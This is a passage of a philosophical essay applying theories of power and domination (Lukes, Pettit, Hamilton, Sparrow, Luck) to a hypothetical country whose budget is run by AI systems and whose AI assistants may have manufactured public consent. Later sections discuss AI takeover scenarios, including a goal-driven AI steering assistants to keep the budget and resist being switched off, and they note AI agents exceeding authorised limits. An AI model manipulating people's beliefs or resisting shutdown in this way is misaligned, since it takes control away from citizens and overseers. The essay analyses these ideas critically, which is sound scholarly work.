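Lukes also defended the third dimension against doubts that it exists. The political scientist James Scott drew on studies of slavery, serfdom and caste to argue that subordinate people rarely accept their position. They act deferential to stay safe and voice their dissent in private, in songs, jokes and gossip. Lukes accepted much of this evidence, but thought that it came from openly brutal societies, where pretence is most likely, and that one person can both pretend and believe. In the budget case, a researcher could test Scott's argument by checking whether citizens who praise the arrangement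 to pollsters ridicule it among friends. If they do, their wants have not been formed for them, and the problem is fear or a missing outlet for complaint.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, raised a different objection. He argued that people adjust their own wants to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides, without anyone persuading him, that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Rulers, he thought, cannot plausibly bring about such resignation on purpose. Lukes replied that other people may well encourage this adjustment, and that power can shape wants without anyone intending it. He quoted John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1869 that men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one" and had turned the whole of women's education to that end.

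Lukes also used the economist Amartya Sen's discussion of a health survey taken in India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Women were more deprived than men in health and nutrition, but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers. Sen read this as a sign that people can learn to overlook their own deprivation. In a note, Lukes allowed that the widows might instead have known how they felt and followed a custom that women do not complain. The figures are strong evidence that a survey can miss suffering, but they do not settle whether the people who suffer are unaware of it.

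In 2005 Lukes was both more demanding and more evasive about testing than he had been earlier. He urged researchers to look for observable mechanisms of the third dimension of power and for ways to falsify claims about it. But he added that if these attempts fail, the power may still exist and researchers may lack the tools to find it. This is logically possible, since an unfalsifiable claim can be true, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that the power is there.

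In the Circus Bazaar preface, Lukes warns that searching beneath a consensus invites "facile and unsupported claims of responsibility" and, at the extreme, conspiracy theories. One of his claims in the preface does not fully meet his own 1974 standard. He writes that support for Donald Trump is to all appearances consensual, but that it is secured by processes supporters largely do not notice and works against many of their interests, such as social security and public health. He names some mechanisms, including political rhetoric detached from facts, but he does not show what these voters would otherwise have wanted. A voter who cares more about immigration than about public health could fairly object that Lukes had chosen her interests for her.

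### The budget case on both versions

Under the revised definition, the consensus about the budget may count as a case of power before anyone has shown that it harms the citizens. The firms behind the assistants would only need the ability to secure the public's compliance by limiting which options people hear about or take seriously. A claim about this ability is also easier to test than one about the past. Researchers could give some citizens an assistant that presents the case against the arrangement and measure how much their support changes. If it changes a great deal, whoever sets the assistants' answers has a considerable capacity to shape opinion, even if they have never used it on purpose.

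Lukes would rate that capacity higher if it covered more issues and worked in more circumstances. A firm whose assistant can change people's minds about schools, taxes and policing in any year has more power than one whose assistant can do so only about the budget, and only in a year when the ministers are unpopular. But this power doesn't establish subjugation, just as a trusted teacher's influence wouldn't. The critic would have to show domination, which again raises the question of harm.

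The 1974 version includes harm in its definition of power. A critic who applies it to the original budget case, without the court records, must first name someone who could have acted differently. The firms are the obvious candidates, but it is unclear from the case whether they knew, or could have known, that their assistants favoured the arrangement. Internal documents might provide evidence of this.

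The critic must then describe the mechanism. If records of the conversations survive, someone can count how often the assistants recommended AI control and how often they left out the arguments against it. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make it plausible that conversation can shift opinion, but the critic also needs evidence that repeated conversations have a lasting effect.

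The critic has weaker evidence for the relevant counterfactual, which is how many citizens would back the arrangement if their assistants had not favoured it. The 50% support of five years earlier does not provide that number. In the variant with the court records, the neighbouring country where support stayed at 50% gives a much better estimate, if the two countries were otherwise alike.

Even in that variant, the critic has no evidence that the arrangement is against the citizens' real interests. The records would show that managers manufactured the agreement, but people can be tricked into something that is good for them. The citizens' present approval cannot settle the matter, because the assistants helped produce it, and neither can the critic's disapproval, because Lukes leaves the choice to the people concerned.

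His own example of a suitable condition, democratic participation, is not available, because the country no longer has any means of reversing the arrangement. If it restored the vote, people would be voting after five years of advice from their assistants. The government could switch the assistants off for some months beforehand, but Benton's objection would apply to whoever decided how many months were enough. The arrangement's defenders do not know what the citizens would have chosen on their own either, so they cannot cite the 90% as proof that it serves the citizens' interests.

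## The republican view: domination without complaint

Republican theorists think that we can reach a verdict on the budget arrangement without knowing what the citizens would have chosen on their own. They look for a power over the citizens that the citizens cannot check, and if they find one, it makes no difference to them whether anyone minds. (Republicans in this sense are heirs to the political thought of ancient Rome and have nothing to do with the American party.)

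The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived this contrast in the late twentieth century. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit considers slaves the clearest example of people without freedom, no matter how much latitude their masters allow them.

### The kind master

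Pettit's best-known definition of domination comes from his book *Republicanism* (1997). The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes its three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other party
2. it can do so on an "arbitrary basis", at its own discretion
3. the interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to the other party

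Suppose a master lets a slave choose her work, her friends and her bedtime, and never changes his mind. He still meets all three conditions for domination, because he could forbid any of these things tomorrow, he would need nobody's agreement, and the choices are ones she would otherwise make for herself. Berlin, who defined liberty as the absence of interference, would find little to object to in her daily life. Republicans reply that she is still dominated, because she makes these choices only with her master's permission.

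Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire staff for speaking for or against the government, but who lets them say what they like at election time. They speak without interference, but only because the employer is willing to allow it.

Domination requires a power that already exists. Pettit distinguishes an agent who can interfere now if it wants to from one that might someday gain that power. A worker whose contract protects her political opinions may worry that a future owner will rewrite it, and her worry should depend on how likely that is, but nobody dominates her in the meantime. If her present employer can already dismiss her for her opinions, she has a complaint even if the employer is very unlikely to do so.

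Pettit holds that someone can be dominated without being aware of it, and may learn of it only afterwards. A tenant might discover that her late landlord had a legal right to evict her at a day's notice. She never worried about eviction, but she was in his power the whole time she lived there. The dominating party, however, must know what it is able to do, because an agent cannot use a power at will without knowing that it has that power.

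Niko Kolodny, whose theory Pettit compares with his own, gives feelings a larger place. He thinks the main complaint is *subordination*, or ranking as another person's inferior, which requires the people involved to register the difference in power. Contented people can still be subordinated, because Kolodny counts gratitude for the kindly use of power as a way of submitting to it. A citizen in the budget case who feels thankful for a fair budget might therefore be subordinated, but only to other human beings, since Kolodny does not think anyone can be the inferior of an institution.

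### From arbitrary to uncontrolled power

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit at first linked arbitrary power with power that fails to track the interests of the people subject to it, and he measured those interests by what people avow or are ready to avow. He never meant power used without good reasons, though the word "arbitrary" suggests that.

In the budget case, 90 per cent of the citizens avow an interest in leaving the money to the AI systems, so by this measure a power that does as they wish would not look arbitrary. The encyclopedia notes the general problem that if we go by what people actually value, we cannot recognise the domination of people whom someone has thoroughly brainwashed. Some theorists go instead by what people have good reason to value, but then somebody has to decide what that is, which reopens the argument over real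 interests.

Pettit now prefers to speak of *uncontrolled* interference, meaning interference "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end", a phrase Luck quotes from Pettit's 2012 book *On the People's Terms*. If a man asks a friend to lock up his whisky and return the key only on a day's notice, the friend interferes with his drinking, but under the man's own instructions. Pettit writes elsewhere that a hindrance reduces someone's freedom only if it is not subject to that person's will.

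It is harder to say who controls a power when it governs millions of people. Citizens disagree about what the state should do, so none can expect every law to be one she would have written. Pettit concludes that citizens must constrain the state together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an individual voter in a large country hardly controls anything, and that if republicans ask only for a *fair* share of control, they bring a moral judgement back into the definition.

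Frank Lovett, another leading republican theorist, at first tried to avoid this difficulty by requiring only that rules constrain power. In his 2010 account, one party dominates another when the weaker party would find it hard to leave the relationship, the stronger party has more power, and no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain that power. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules would still favour the group, and nobody else would have helped draft them, but Lovett thought they would reduce domination because the rulers could no longer do as they pleased. He accepted that even racial segregation in the American South might have stopped being domination, while remaining oppressive, if officials had followed its rules strictly.

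Lovett later dropped the requirement of unequal power, after the philosopher Andreas Schmidt described two equally skilled gunslingers, each at the other's mercy. Lovett now thinks any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices could reduce domination.

Suppose judges in the budget country hold the AI systems to a published spending formula that voters cannot change. Lovett's early account implies that the formula substantially reduces domination. Pettit would object that the citizens control neither the formula nor the people who drafted it. Pettit has the better case, since publishing the formula helps a pensioner plan her year but gives her no way to get rid of it.

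### When shaping wants is interference

Pettit says that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Misrepresentation includes deceiving people and manipulating "their perception or understanding of the option". If interference meant only force and threats, the assistants in the budget case would be harmless by definition.

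Changing what people want is not on Pettit's list, so for him it counts as interference only when it works in one of the listed ways. An assistant that falsely told citizens that ministers would cut their pensions would be interfering with their choice. An assistant that kept leaving out the case against the arrangement would probably be interfering too, because it would distort their understanding of the alternatives. But if an assistant were so pleasant and competent that people gradually lost interest in public finance, their wants would change without anyone removing or misdescribing an option. Pettit's list does not make this interference, nor does it include persuading people with honest evidence.

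Pettit also assumes that agents interfere knowingly. If the assistants leaned towards AI control and nobody at the firms had noticed, then on his view the firms would not have interfered with anyone, even where Lukes would hold them responsible because they could have found out. But a firm can dominate people before it interferes with them. The managers surely know that they can retune their assistants to mislead people about public spending, and if nothing outside the firm restrains them, they already have the power that domination requires.

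### Facts about control

The budget case involves two powers. The AI systems allocate public money, and the firms decide how the assistants answer questions about it. (Some republicans doubt that software can dominate anyone, in which case the people who own or run the systems would take its place.) A republican would ask the same four questions about each power.

| Fact to establish | Evidence about the budget systems | Evidence about the assistants |
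|---|---|---|
| Whether people can see what the systems aim at | Published objectives and accounts that outsiders can check | Outside tests for a lean in the answers, and access to tuning records |
| Whether they can change those aims | A law or vote that has altered the spending priorities | A public body that can order a firm to retune, or real choice among independent assistants |
| Whether they can reverse the arrangement | A working procedure for returning the money to ministers | Other sources of information that people can turn to at little cost |
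| Whether they can win a challenge | Spending decisions that courts or tribunals have overturned | Complaints that have led a firm to correct its answers |

Nothing in the table depends on what the citizens want. Observers who disagree about the citizens' real interests can still agree on whether a procedure for reversal exists, without deciding whether the retired nurse's satisfaction is really her own.

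A republican should withdraw the charge of domination if the citizens could take back the budget within a year and tribunals had overturned some of the systems' decisions against the wishes of the people running them. But in the original case, the means of taking back the budget have lapsed, which counts heavily against the arrangement whatever the other answers are.

Republicans still rely on a counterfactual claim, that a challenge would fail if somebody made one. This claim is easier to check than one about what people would have wanted had they grown up with different influences, because a lawyer can read the statute or a citizen can bring a test case.

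Republicans also need some value judgements. Pettit calls domination clearly objectionable when it threatens people's *basic liberties*, the choices important for flourishing in their society, such as moving home, associating with others and gaining access to material resources. He also has to say how much security is enough, and he allows that people may not need protection against trivial penalties. A republican does not need to settle whether a say in the national budget is a basic liberty, because whoever controls pensions, taxes and hospitals can affect almost every choice on Pettit's list.

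### Values that leave the controls unused

Now imagine that the country still votes each year on whether to return the budget to ministers. Each year people discuss the question with their AI assistants, and 90% vote no. The citizens have the control over the budget that republicans ask for.

The political theorist Michael J. Thompson thinks republicans overlook the power at work in such cases, which he calls *constitutive domination*. In *The two faces of domination in republican political theory*, he describes how a community's norms, institutions and values "shape the rationality of subjects" so that they accept power as legitimate. They do not think of this power as arbitrary, so they have no reason to contest it.

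According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson argues that Pettit and his followers took slavery and despotism as their models and so concentrated on relationships that rest on the threat of violence. In modern societies, ideology maintains much of the domination, for example when people who lose from the transfer of public goods to private elites accept it as natural. The encyclopedia also describes a worker who takes whatever meaningless job is available because his self-respect depends on not being a "slacker". Republicans can tell him that he is free to resign, but this does not help him because he would be ashamed to.

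Thompson has found a real gap, since a procedure for challenge protects only people who might want to use it. But he must also distinguish values that power has formed from values that people simply share. He proposes the common interest as the standard, and critics can disagree about that as easily as about real interests. Lovett has objected to standards of this kind, arguing that once we know what the common good requires, we no longer need a theory of domination.

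In the country with the yearly vote, even if the citizens control the budget, they may have no control over what the firms make the assistants say. A republican can condemn the firms' unchecked power to mislead voters without claiming to know how anyone would otherwise have voted. This objection does not cover values that spread through a society with nobody in a position to direct them, such as the worker's shame about resigning.

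### Power that is kind or never used

The emphasis on capacity creates a problem in the case of the neighbouring country, where the firms could have tuned their assistants but never did. If the public there had no more control over the assistants, republicans must say that both publics were dominated, although managers manufactured agreement in only one of the countries. Pettit can add that the public whose agreement was manufactured also suffered actual interference. But the finding of domination alone does not establish whether anyone manufactured the consensus, which is what many critics mean when they call contented people subjugated.

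Critics have collected similar cases, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that naturally persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings, and it seems odd to accuse them of domination if they never try. Caring for others raises the same problem, since a nurse who cleans a wound could infect it instead. Pettit has accepted that where there are no laws, loving parents dominate their children just as cruel ones do. Friedman and Eva Kittay, a philosopher of care, would reserve the word "domination" for power that somebody abuses or tries to abuse.

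The philosopher Victoria Costa objects that if the word "domination" is restricted in this way, a wife who avoids her husband's violence by constantly flattering him would not count as dominated, because he never has to act. It is better to ask what people can do without facing consequences. Parents in a country that enforces laws against child abuse are physically able to harm their children, but not with impunity. Pettit also allows that social norms and the fear of disgrace can be enough of a check. Republicans therefore object to kindness only when it depends entirely on the kind person's will. For an AI firm, the remedy might be as modest as an independent auditor and a fine.

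A promise by the firm would not be enough. Neo-republicans, who follow Skinner and Pettit, deny that the powerful can reduce domination by restraining themselves, since they can change their minds.

The republican view may also imply that domination is everywhere. Any person's neighbours could overpower her if enough of them joined forces, so the political scientist Keith Dowding and others have asked whether everyone is always dominated. If so, the claim that someone is dominated would be as empty as an unfalsifiable one, because it would be true under any arrangement. Pettit replies that a crowd dominates someone only if its members know that they would have one another's support. His example is a person who enters a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him if he told the newcomer to leave. Strangers on a train with no such understanding do not dominate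 the other passengers.

### Algorithms that choose what people see

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the companies behind digital advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users, because they can influence what people do and think without answering to them.

Hamilton's simplest example is a man shopping online for an engagement ring who uses a private browser so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. Hamilton says that nobody has interfered with the man, but that he changes his behaviour as a slave might flatter a master. The comparison fails by Hamilton's own standard. He holds that interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and he excuses a passenger who unknowingly takes another traveller's favourite seat. An advertiser that spoiled the surprise would be just as unaware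 of what it had done.

Hamilton is more convincing about belief. He cites an experiment on Facebook in which researchers made users' feeds more positive or more negative and found that the users' own posts changed in the same direction. He also cites reporting that YouTube's recommendations account for more than 70% of the time people spend on the site. He grants that recent research has dispelled at least some fears about harm from social media algorithms, but he argues that even if the algorithms radicalise nobody, their potential to influence people still compromises liberty.

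The argument is sound about unused power. A study of how a feed affects people today is little evidence of what the company could do by changing the feed. But the companies must actually have this power, and evidence can count against that. If experimenters slanted feeds in many ways and users' opinions hardly moved, Hamilton could not defend his claim that the companies can shape opinion at will by appealing to unused power.

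Users can delete their accounts, but Hamilton replies that to escape data collection they would also have to give up email and cloud storage, and that they would still live under politicians elected by other people who had used the platforms. The reply is strongest where a platform is hard to avoid, as Lovett's early requirement that exit be burdensome would also suggest.

Hamilton also describes political decisions that companies made for whole electorates. X, the social network, complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some content before an important election. OpenAI blocked a man named Victor Miller from its service after he used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor. Hamilton thinks blocking him may have been reasonable, but he objects that a private company could remove a potential candidate without answering to voters.

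Hamilton proposes that platforms explain each recommendation and let users override it, and he welcomes existing features such as the "Not Interested" button. A user who presses it can get rid of posts about golf, but she cannot change what the algorithm is designed to achieve, and the company can remove the button. He therefore puts more weight on public institutions, including international ones, since many of the companies operate across borders. He accepts the objection that newspapers and television have long had similar power, and says that republicans could criticise them too.

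### A friendly superintelligence

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that, if we are lucky, machines more intelligent than us might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be bad even if the machines were kind. As Luck sets out the argument before replying to it, people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human and well disposed towards us, could still interfere in our choices whenever it wanted to. We should therefore not want it to exist.

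Sparrow answers the objection that the AI would interfere only for our good by saying that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. If it consulted us first, he argues, we would still need some way to stop it when it failed to convince us. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He also considers whether its designers could make it incapable of wanting to harm us, but wonders whether a thing with such limits would be an agent, and so whether it would be genuinely intelligent.

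Luck rightly finds this last answer weak, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. Pettit's own theory is more open than Sparrow is to the idea that an internal limit can reduce domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit allows that an internal obstacle can do so if it disables the agent as a deep-seated neurosis would. So an AI that truly could not form the wish to interfere might not dominate anyone, though whoever built in that limit and could remove it might.

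The rest of Sparrow's argument holds if nobody can check the AI's power, and the AI's intelligence matters only because it makes that power harder to check. A simple budgeting program would also be a country's master in the republican sense if the country could no longer take back control of the money. A superintelligence that people could reliably overrule would not be their master, however much cleverer it was.

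Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this must be bad. He compares the superintelligence with God, who he thinks is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good, a view he takes from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. God could interfere in our choices at will, and we could neither control nor overthrow him. Luck argues that if Sparrow is right, we should want God not to exist, so anyone who hopes that God exists has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. He rejects the claim that we should want to be free without limit.

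To support this, Luck imagines a future in which humanity has grown decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would allow the attack. An AI that could act against them would step in, and he thinks this is clearly the better future. He concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, the most freedom we can have under a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right. He compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents should dominate their children, but only as much as good care requires.

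The comparison with God will not persuade people who would be just as unhappy to live under an unchecked God. It is imperfect for everyone else too, because Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was friendly, and in the budget case they would probably do so by asking their assistants. Luck admits that he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. In a country where AI has shaped what people want, the public's confidence would be poor evidence that such an AI was the right kind of agent.

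Luck's story about the aliens shows that somebody ought to restrain a violent humanity. Republicans agree that laws should stop people from dominating others, but they would prefer a guardian that answers to those it governs. A court on which the aliens had judges could also have forbidden the attack. Luck could reply that no such court may be possible, and that an unaccountable guardian would then be better than none. That would be a good reason to put up with a master, but the people living under one would still be unfree in Pettit's sense.

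A powerful AI might even leave people with less domination overall, by protecting them from violent spouses, criminals and bullying employers. A king who crushed every petty tyrant in his realm could have offered his subjects the same bargain. Republicans rejected it because the subjects would then have had no protection from the king. Parents are a poor model for such a ruler because their power over their children normally ends when the children grow up, while the power of the AI systems in the budget case has no set end.

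### Looking others in the eye

Pettit judges how much protection is enough by what he calls the *eyeball test*. People have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. Sparrow uses the test as further evidence against a friendly superintelligence, arguing that we could not meet such a being as an equal and so would in effect be its pets. Luck notes that God would also fail the test.

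Watching how people behave is a good way to apply the test only if they have an accurate sense of where they stand. A visitor to an office can often tell who is afraid of whom by noticing who stops talking when the manager comes in. Assistants that had shaped citizens' wants could take that accurate sense away. The retired nurse speaks of the AI systems without fear, and would speak of them the same way whether the public firmly controlled them or no one could. Anyone judging by her manner would pass the arrangement even if it ought to fail.

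Pettit avoids this mistake by asking whether people have *good reason* for fear or deference, not whether they feel any. He notes that a free person may be timid and an unfree one defiant. But to find out whether the nurse has good reason to be afraid, an investigator has to return to the facts about control. The eyeball test can help decide how much control is enough, but it is not independent evidence that people have it.

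Pettit also expects that domination will usually become obvious to everyone, and that people will then respond with the fear or deference it gives them reason to feel. This is less likely when the powerful have shaped what people want, especially if people learn about the powerful from assistants that the powerful control. Deferential behaviour can still be informative when it does appear. If hospital directors in the budget country began praising the AI systems in every application for money, that would be a sign of dependence, even if they all told a researcher that they were perfectly happy with the arrangement.

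## Must someone hold the power?

When hospital directors flatter the AI systems that control the national budget, they may be trying to win the favour of the systems, the company that runs them, or the officials who adopted them. Or perhaps nobody is in charge, and the directors are adapting to an arrangement that developed without anyone choosing it. Lukes and the republicans both attribute power to *agents*, parties that can choose between courses of action. On either view, the citizens are subjugated only if some agent has them in its power.

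### Why Lukes excludes machines

In the Circus Bazaar preface, Lukes declines to predict how AI will affect power, because he thinks nobody can make confident claims about its effects while they are still happening. He says only that AI obviously favours people with the expertise to use it over people without. He is much firmer that, in social and political life, we attribute power to individuals and groups whom we hold responsible, and not to impersonal forces, machines or algorithms.

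Lukes cites Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people mistake these models for agents. A large language model uses an enormous body of human writing to estimate which words are likely to come next. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine. Farrell and colleagues compare chatbots to fictional characters such as Peter Rabbit, whom storytellers invented to pass on information.

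Lukes adds that AI models lack independent judgement, the capacity to stand back and tell what is moral from what is merely customary. This is a weaker reason, since a tyrant who had lost that capacity would still have power over his subjects.

The comparison with earlier technologies also gives Lukes less support than he needs. Farrell and colleagues liken large models to markets and bureaucracies as well as to print, and markets and bureaucracies can shape people's lives without anyone directing the result. In one of their examples, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where growing instability led to the 2008 financial crisis. If an assistant resembles a market, it is not an agent, but there may also be no person behind it who is responsible for how it changes what people want.

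Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system could in principle learn about the world and set itself new goals as people do, but in March 2025 they judged existing systems to be very far from this. Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi have since repeated in *AI as Social Technology* that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

### An AI with aims of its own

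Suppose the systems running the budget do pursue an aim of their own, such as keeping control of the budget, and steer the citizens' assistants to serve that aim. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would happen to people if AI systems sought and acquired great power. He calls a system goal-driven if it chooses actions because they promote some goal. Such a system could have reason to control people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off.

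Like Lazar, Bales separates "power to" from "power over". In his example, a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do more than before, but so can the people she cures. Likewise, an AI's skill at balancing a budget better than any minister does not in itself take anything from the public. For Bales, domination means illegitimate power over others. He thinks sufficiently capable AI systems in control of crucial institutions would plausibly have such power even if they never used it, as Sparrow had argued about friendly superintelligence. Citing Lukes in a footnote, he adds that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer.

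The argument depends on the AI's goal. A system that only aims to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to control anybody, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, over any period and by any means, might. The AI's abilities also have to fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. If it is too weak, it cannot control people, and if it is strong enough, it may not need their labour or fear their anger, and so have no reason to control them.

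By this reasoning, an AI that wanted to keep the budget would need the citizens' agreement only while they could still take the budget back. Its assistants would be expected to have pushed hardest before the citizens lost that ability and eased off afterwards. An accidental bias would probably not have followed this pattern. But a company that wanted the arrangement would have acted the same way, so the timing alone could not show whether the aim was the AI's or the company's.

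Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he considers the arguments for a takeover speculative. In 2026, AI agents acted outside what their developers had authorised. This shows that developers cannot always control their systems, but not that those systems had lasting aims of their own or any power over the public.

Lazar offers a less demanding test, under which A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent has effective control over A. A program that applies fixed rules fails the test, and the power belongs to whoever installed it. A system might pass if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it operates too fast and too widely for its makers to control. It doesn't have to be conscious or a moral agent. Lazar thinks chat assistants such as ChatGPT already exercise power over their users. This seems hasty,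 because a company that can retrain or withdraw an assistant still has a good deal of control over it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about function, since such systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans, and they leave aside whether AI is conscious. They cite Lukes's book in calling AI systems wielders of power in their own right, although Lukes does not attribute power to machines. Function alone is a poor test of power. The traffic lights of a large city also perform a consequential function for millions of people, but they have no power over anyone, because they could not do otherwise and engineers control them.

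Pettit defines a dominating party as one that can interfere at will and knows that it can, whether or not it is human, so a republican could accuse an AI of domination if there were evidence of both. A pluralist would look for occasions when the systems' spending plans prevailed over ministers' objections. Lukes would look to the people who built the AI instead. If they had lost control of it, he would have to treat it as a natural hazard, even if it were deliberately misleading the citizens to keep their money. His rule against machines works well for tools, but it would be hard to defend if such an AI existed.

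### The company that runs it

Lukes treats a company as a collective agent that could have acted otherwise. Managers who tuned the assistants to favour AI control would be the clearest holders of power in this case. Other managers might reply that the model had learned its views from the public, or that competition left them no choice.

Lukes discusses excuses of this kind with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward in a written dialogue, *Nobody to Shoot?*. He thinks tying power to agents helps us resist powerful people who blame "the system". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, explained the slow federal response by saying that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. But a sheriff in Michigan, Warren Evans, sent food, water and rescuers despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. The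 comparison is imperfect, because sending combat troops into a city raises legal questions that sending water does not. Still, when someone claims to have had no choice, it makes sense to look for others in a similar position who acted differently.

An investigator could examine the AI companies in the same way. If one company found in routine tests that its assistant leaned towards AI control, and corrected this without losing customers, its rivals could have done the same. The companies have a better excuse if every one that corrected its assistant lost users to a more flattering competitor. Even then, Lukes would ask whether they could have agreed on a common standard, since he considers what agents could have done together.

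Republican theorists would ask whether anyone outside the company can check its power to retune the assistants. A company that could no longer correct its models would have lost that power, though it might still be able to withdraw them.

Lazar adds that a company able to move each voter's opinion by a fraction of one per cent has very little power over any one of them. But the same shift could decide an election in an evenly divided electorate, so the company may have a great deal of power over the voters together. The retired nurse could then be right that no company controls her, even if a company controls whether the country keeps the arrangement.

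### The officials who adopted it

Handing over the budget was presumably a public decision, with proposals, votes and perhaps opponents, so it is the part of the case that pluralists are best equipped to study. If officials did it while half the country was still unconvinced, there may have been an open conflict, and a researcher could find out who won.

Lukes would hold the officials to account in more than one way. In the dialogue with Hayward, he distinguishes moral responsibility, which concerns praise and blame, from political responsibility, which can come with an office. A finance minister who took up her post after the handover did not cause it, but people can call on her to put it right. If she could restore a procedure for taking the budget back and does nothing, Lukes would say she has power and exercises it by not acting.

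Hayward doubts that this explains much, since officials act under constraints too. Her example is a suburban official who keeps blocks of flats out of her town. The official answers to current residents, the people who would need the flats can't vote there, and her town must compete with its neighbours for investment and rich residents. Similarly, a finance minister who wanted to restore the procedure would face 90% of the public and perhaps investors who trust the AI more than they trust her.

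Lukes replies that such constraints limit an official's power but do not remove it. He considers officials powerless only if they could not have acted otherwise at all, and he admits that judging when this is so is contentious. That makes the accusation harder to refute, because a critic can nearly always name something else the minister might have tried. It would help to specify in advance what she could realistically have done, such as introducing a bill by a certain date.

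For republicans, officials who can still give the AI systems orders may be the dominating party, depending on how well the citizens can check them. Officials who gave up control for good cannot be, because they no longer hold the power they handed over, although they may deserve more blame than anyone.

### Nobody

Suppose forty independent companies supply the AI assistants. Each trains its model on what people write and adjusts it to please users, who prefer answers that match their own opinions. Every year slightly more people favour AI control, their writing reflects this, and the next models learn from that writing. Nobody planned this, and no company could stop it by changing its own assistant.

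Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to whole societies. They describe people gradually losing influence over society's main systems through existing trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in what AI can do or a hostile AI. They think this loss could amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but that regulation and international coordination could prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises forecasts of this type and identifies their shared assumption that progress in AI will continue uninterrupted. The case of the forty companies does not depend on that assumption, because the loop could run for years on assistants that never improved.

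Hayward and Lukes take their title from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for bulldozing his home. The tractor driver tells him that the orders came from the bank, that the bank gets its orders from the East, and that perhaps there is nobody to shoot.

Hayward thinks that people can be subject to power in such cases. She points to housing in American cities, where a government programme insured mortgages on close to a third of new homes between the 1930s and the early 1960s, and gave less than 2% of them to African Americans. Officials made those decisions, so Lukes can identify who held the power. But the programme also gave white homeowners a lasting interest in property values in segregated suburbs. By 2008 government agencies no longer discriminated in this way, but ordinary families kept the pattern of segregation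 going by moving for good schools and low taxes. Few people would blame those families, but Hayward still counts the laws and institutions behind the pattern as sources of power, because people made them and could change them.

Lukes accepts that structures can contribute to domination, but he keeps the word "power" for cases where somebody could realistically have made a difference. He adds that people can criticise and change a structure without calling it powerful. Lazar also keeps the word for agents, because he thinks other concepts can describe what structures do. Pettit's definition gives a similar result in the case of the forty companies, because the citizens have lost control of the budget and no one else has gained it.

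Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, but a critic can misuse the freedom to move between the two. Suppose she accuses the AI, and investigators find that it has no aims. She then accuses the company, whose records are clean, then the officials, who turn out to have had no choice, and finally "the structure". Each time a suspect is cleared, she keeps the accusation and names a new suspect, like the believers in hidden rulers in Dahl's regress of covert leaders. To avoid this, she should say at the start whom she accuses and what evidence would clear them.

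A charge against the structure can also fail. Hayward is concerned with constraints that are social in origin, significant, unequal and remediable. If opinion had moved as much among people who never used an assistant, the loop would not be a significant cause. If everyone, including the companies' owners, had lost the same influence over the budget, it would be hard to call the constraint unequal. The loss may well be equal in the budget case, which would then fit Hayward's account poorly, because that account deals with some people gaining at the expense of others.

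### Foucault and power without a headquarters

In *The Deployment of Sexuality*, part of the first volume of his *History of Sexuality*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) described power relations as "both intentional and nonsubjective". People who exercise power have aims and make calculations, but no individual decides the overall pattern, and he advised readers not to look for a headquarters behind it. For example, a teacher seats her pupils in rows to keep order, an inspector gives high marks to quiet classrooms, and parents choose schools with high marks. Together, these choices teach a generation of children to sit still, although nobody decided that they should.

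Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, explains that for Foucault power exists only in relations between people, when some try to direct what others do. It often works by making something attractive, without any threat. Both sides must have some freedom, so resistance is always possible. Foucault thought that no society could do without such relations, and he did not consider them bad in themselves. He distinguished them from domination, where one side has little or no room to resist or reverse the relation. (Freyenhagen finds that he wavered between treating domination as the far end of a scale and as a separate category.)

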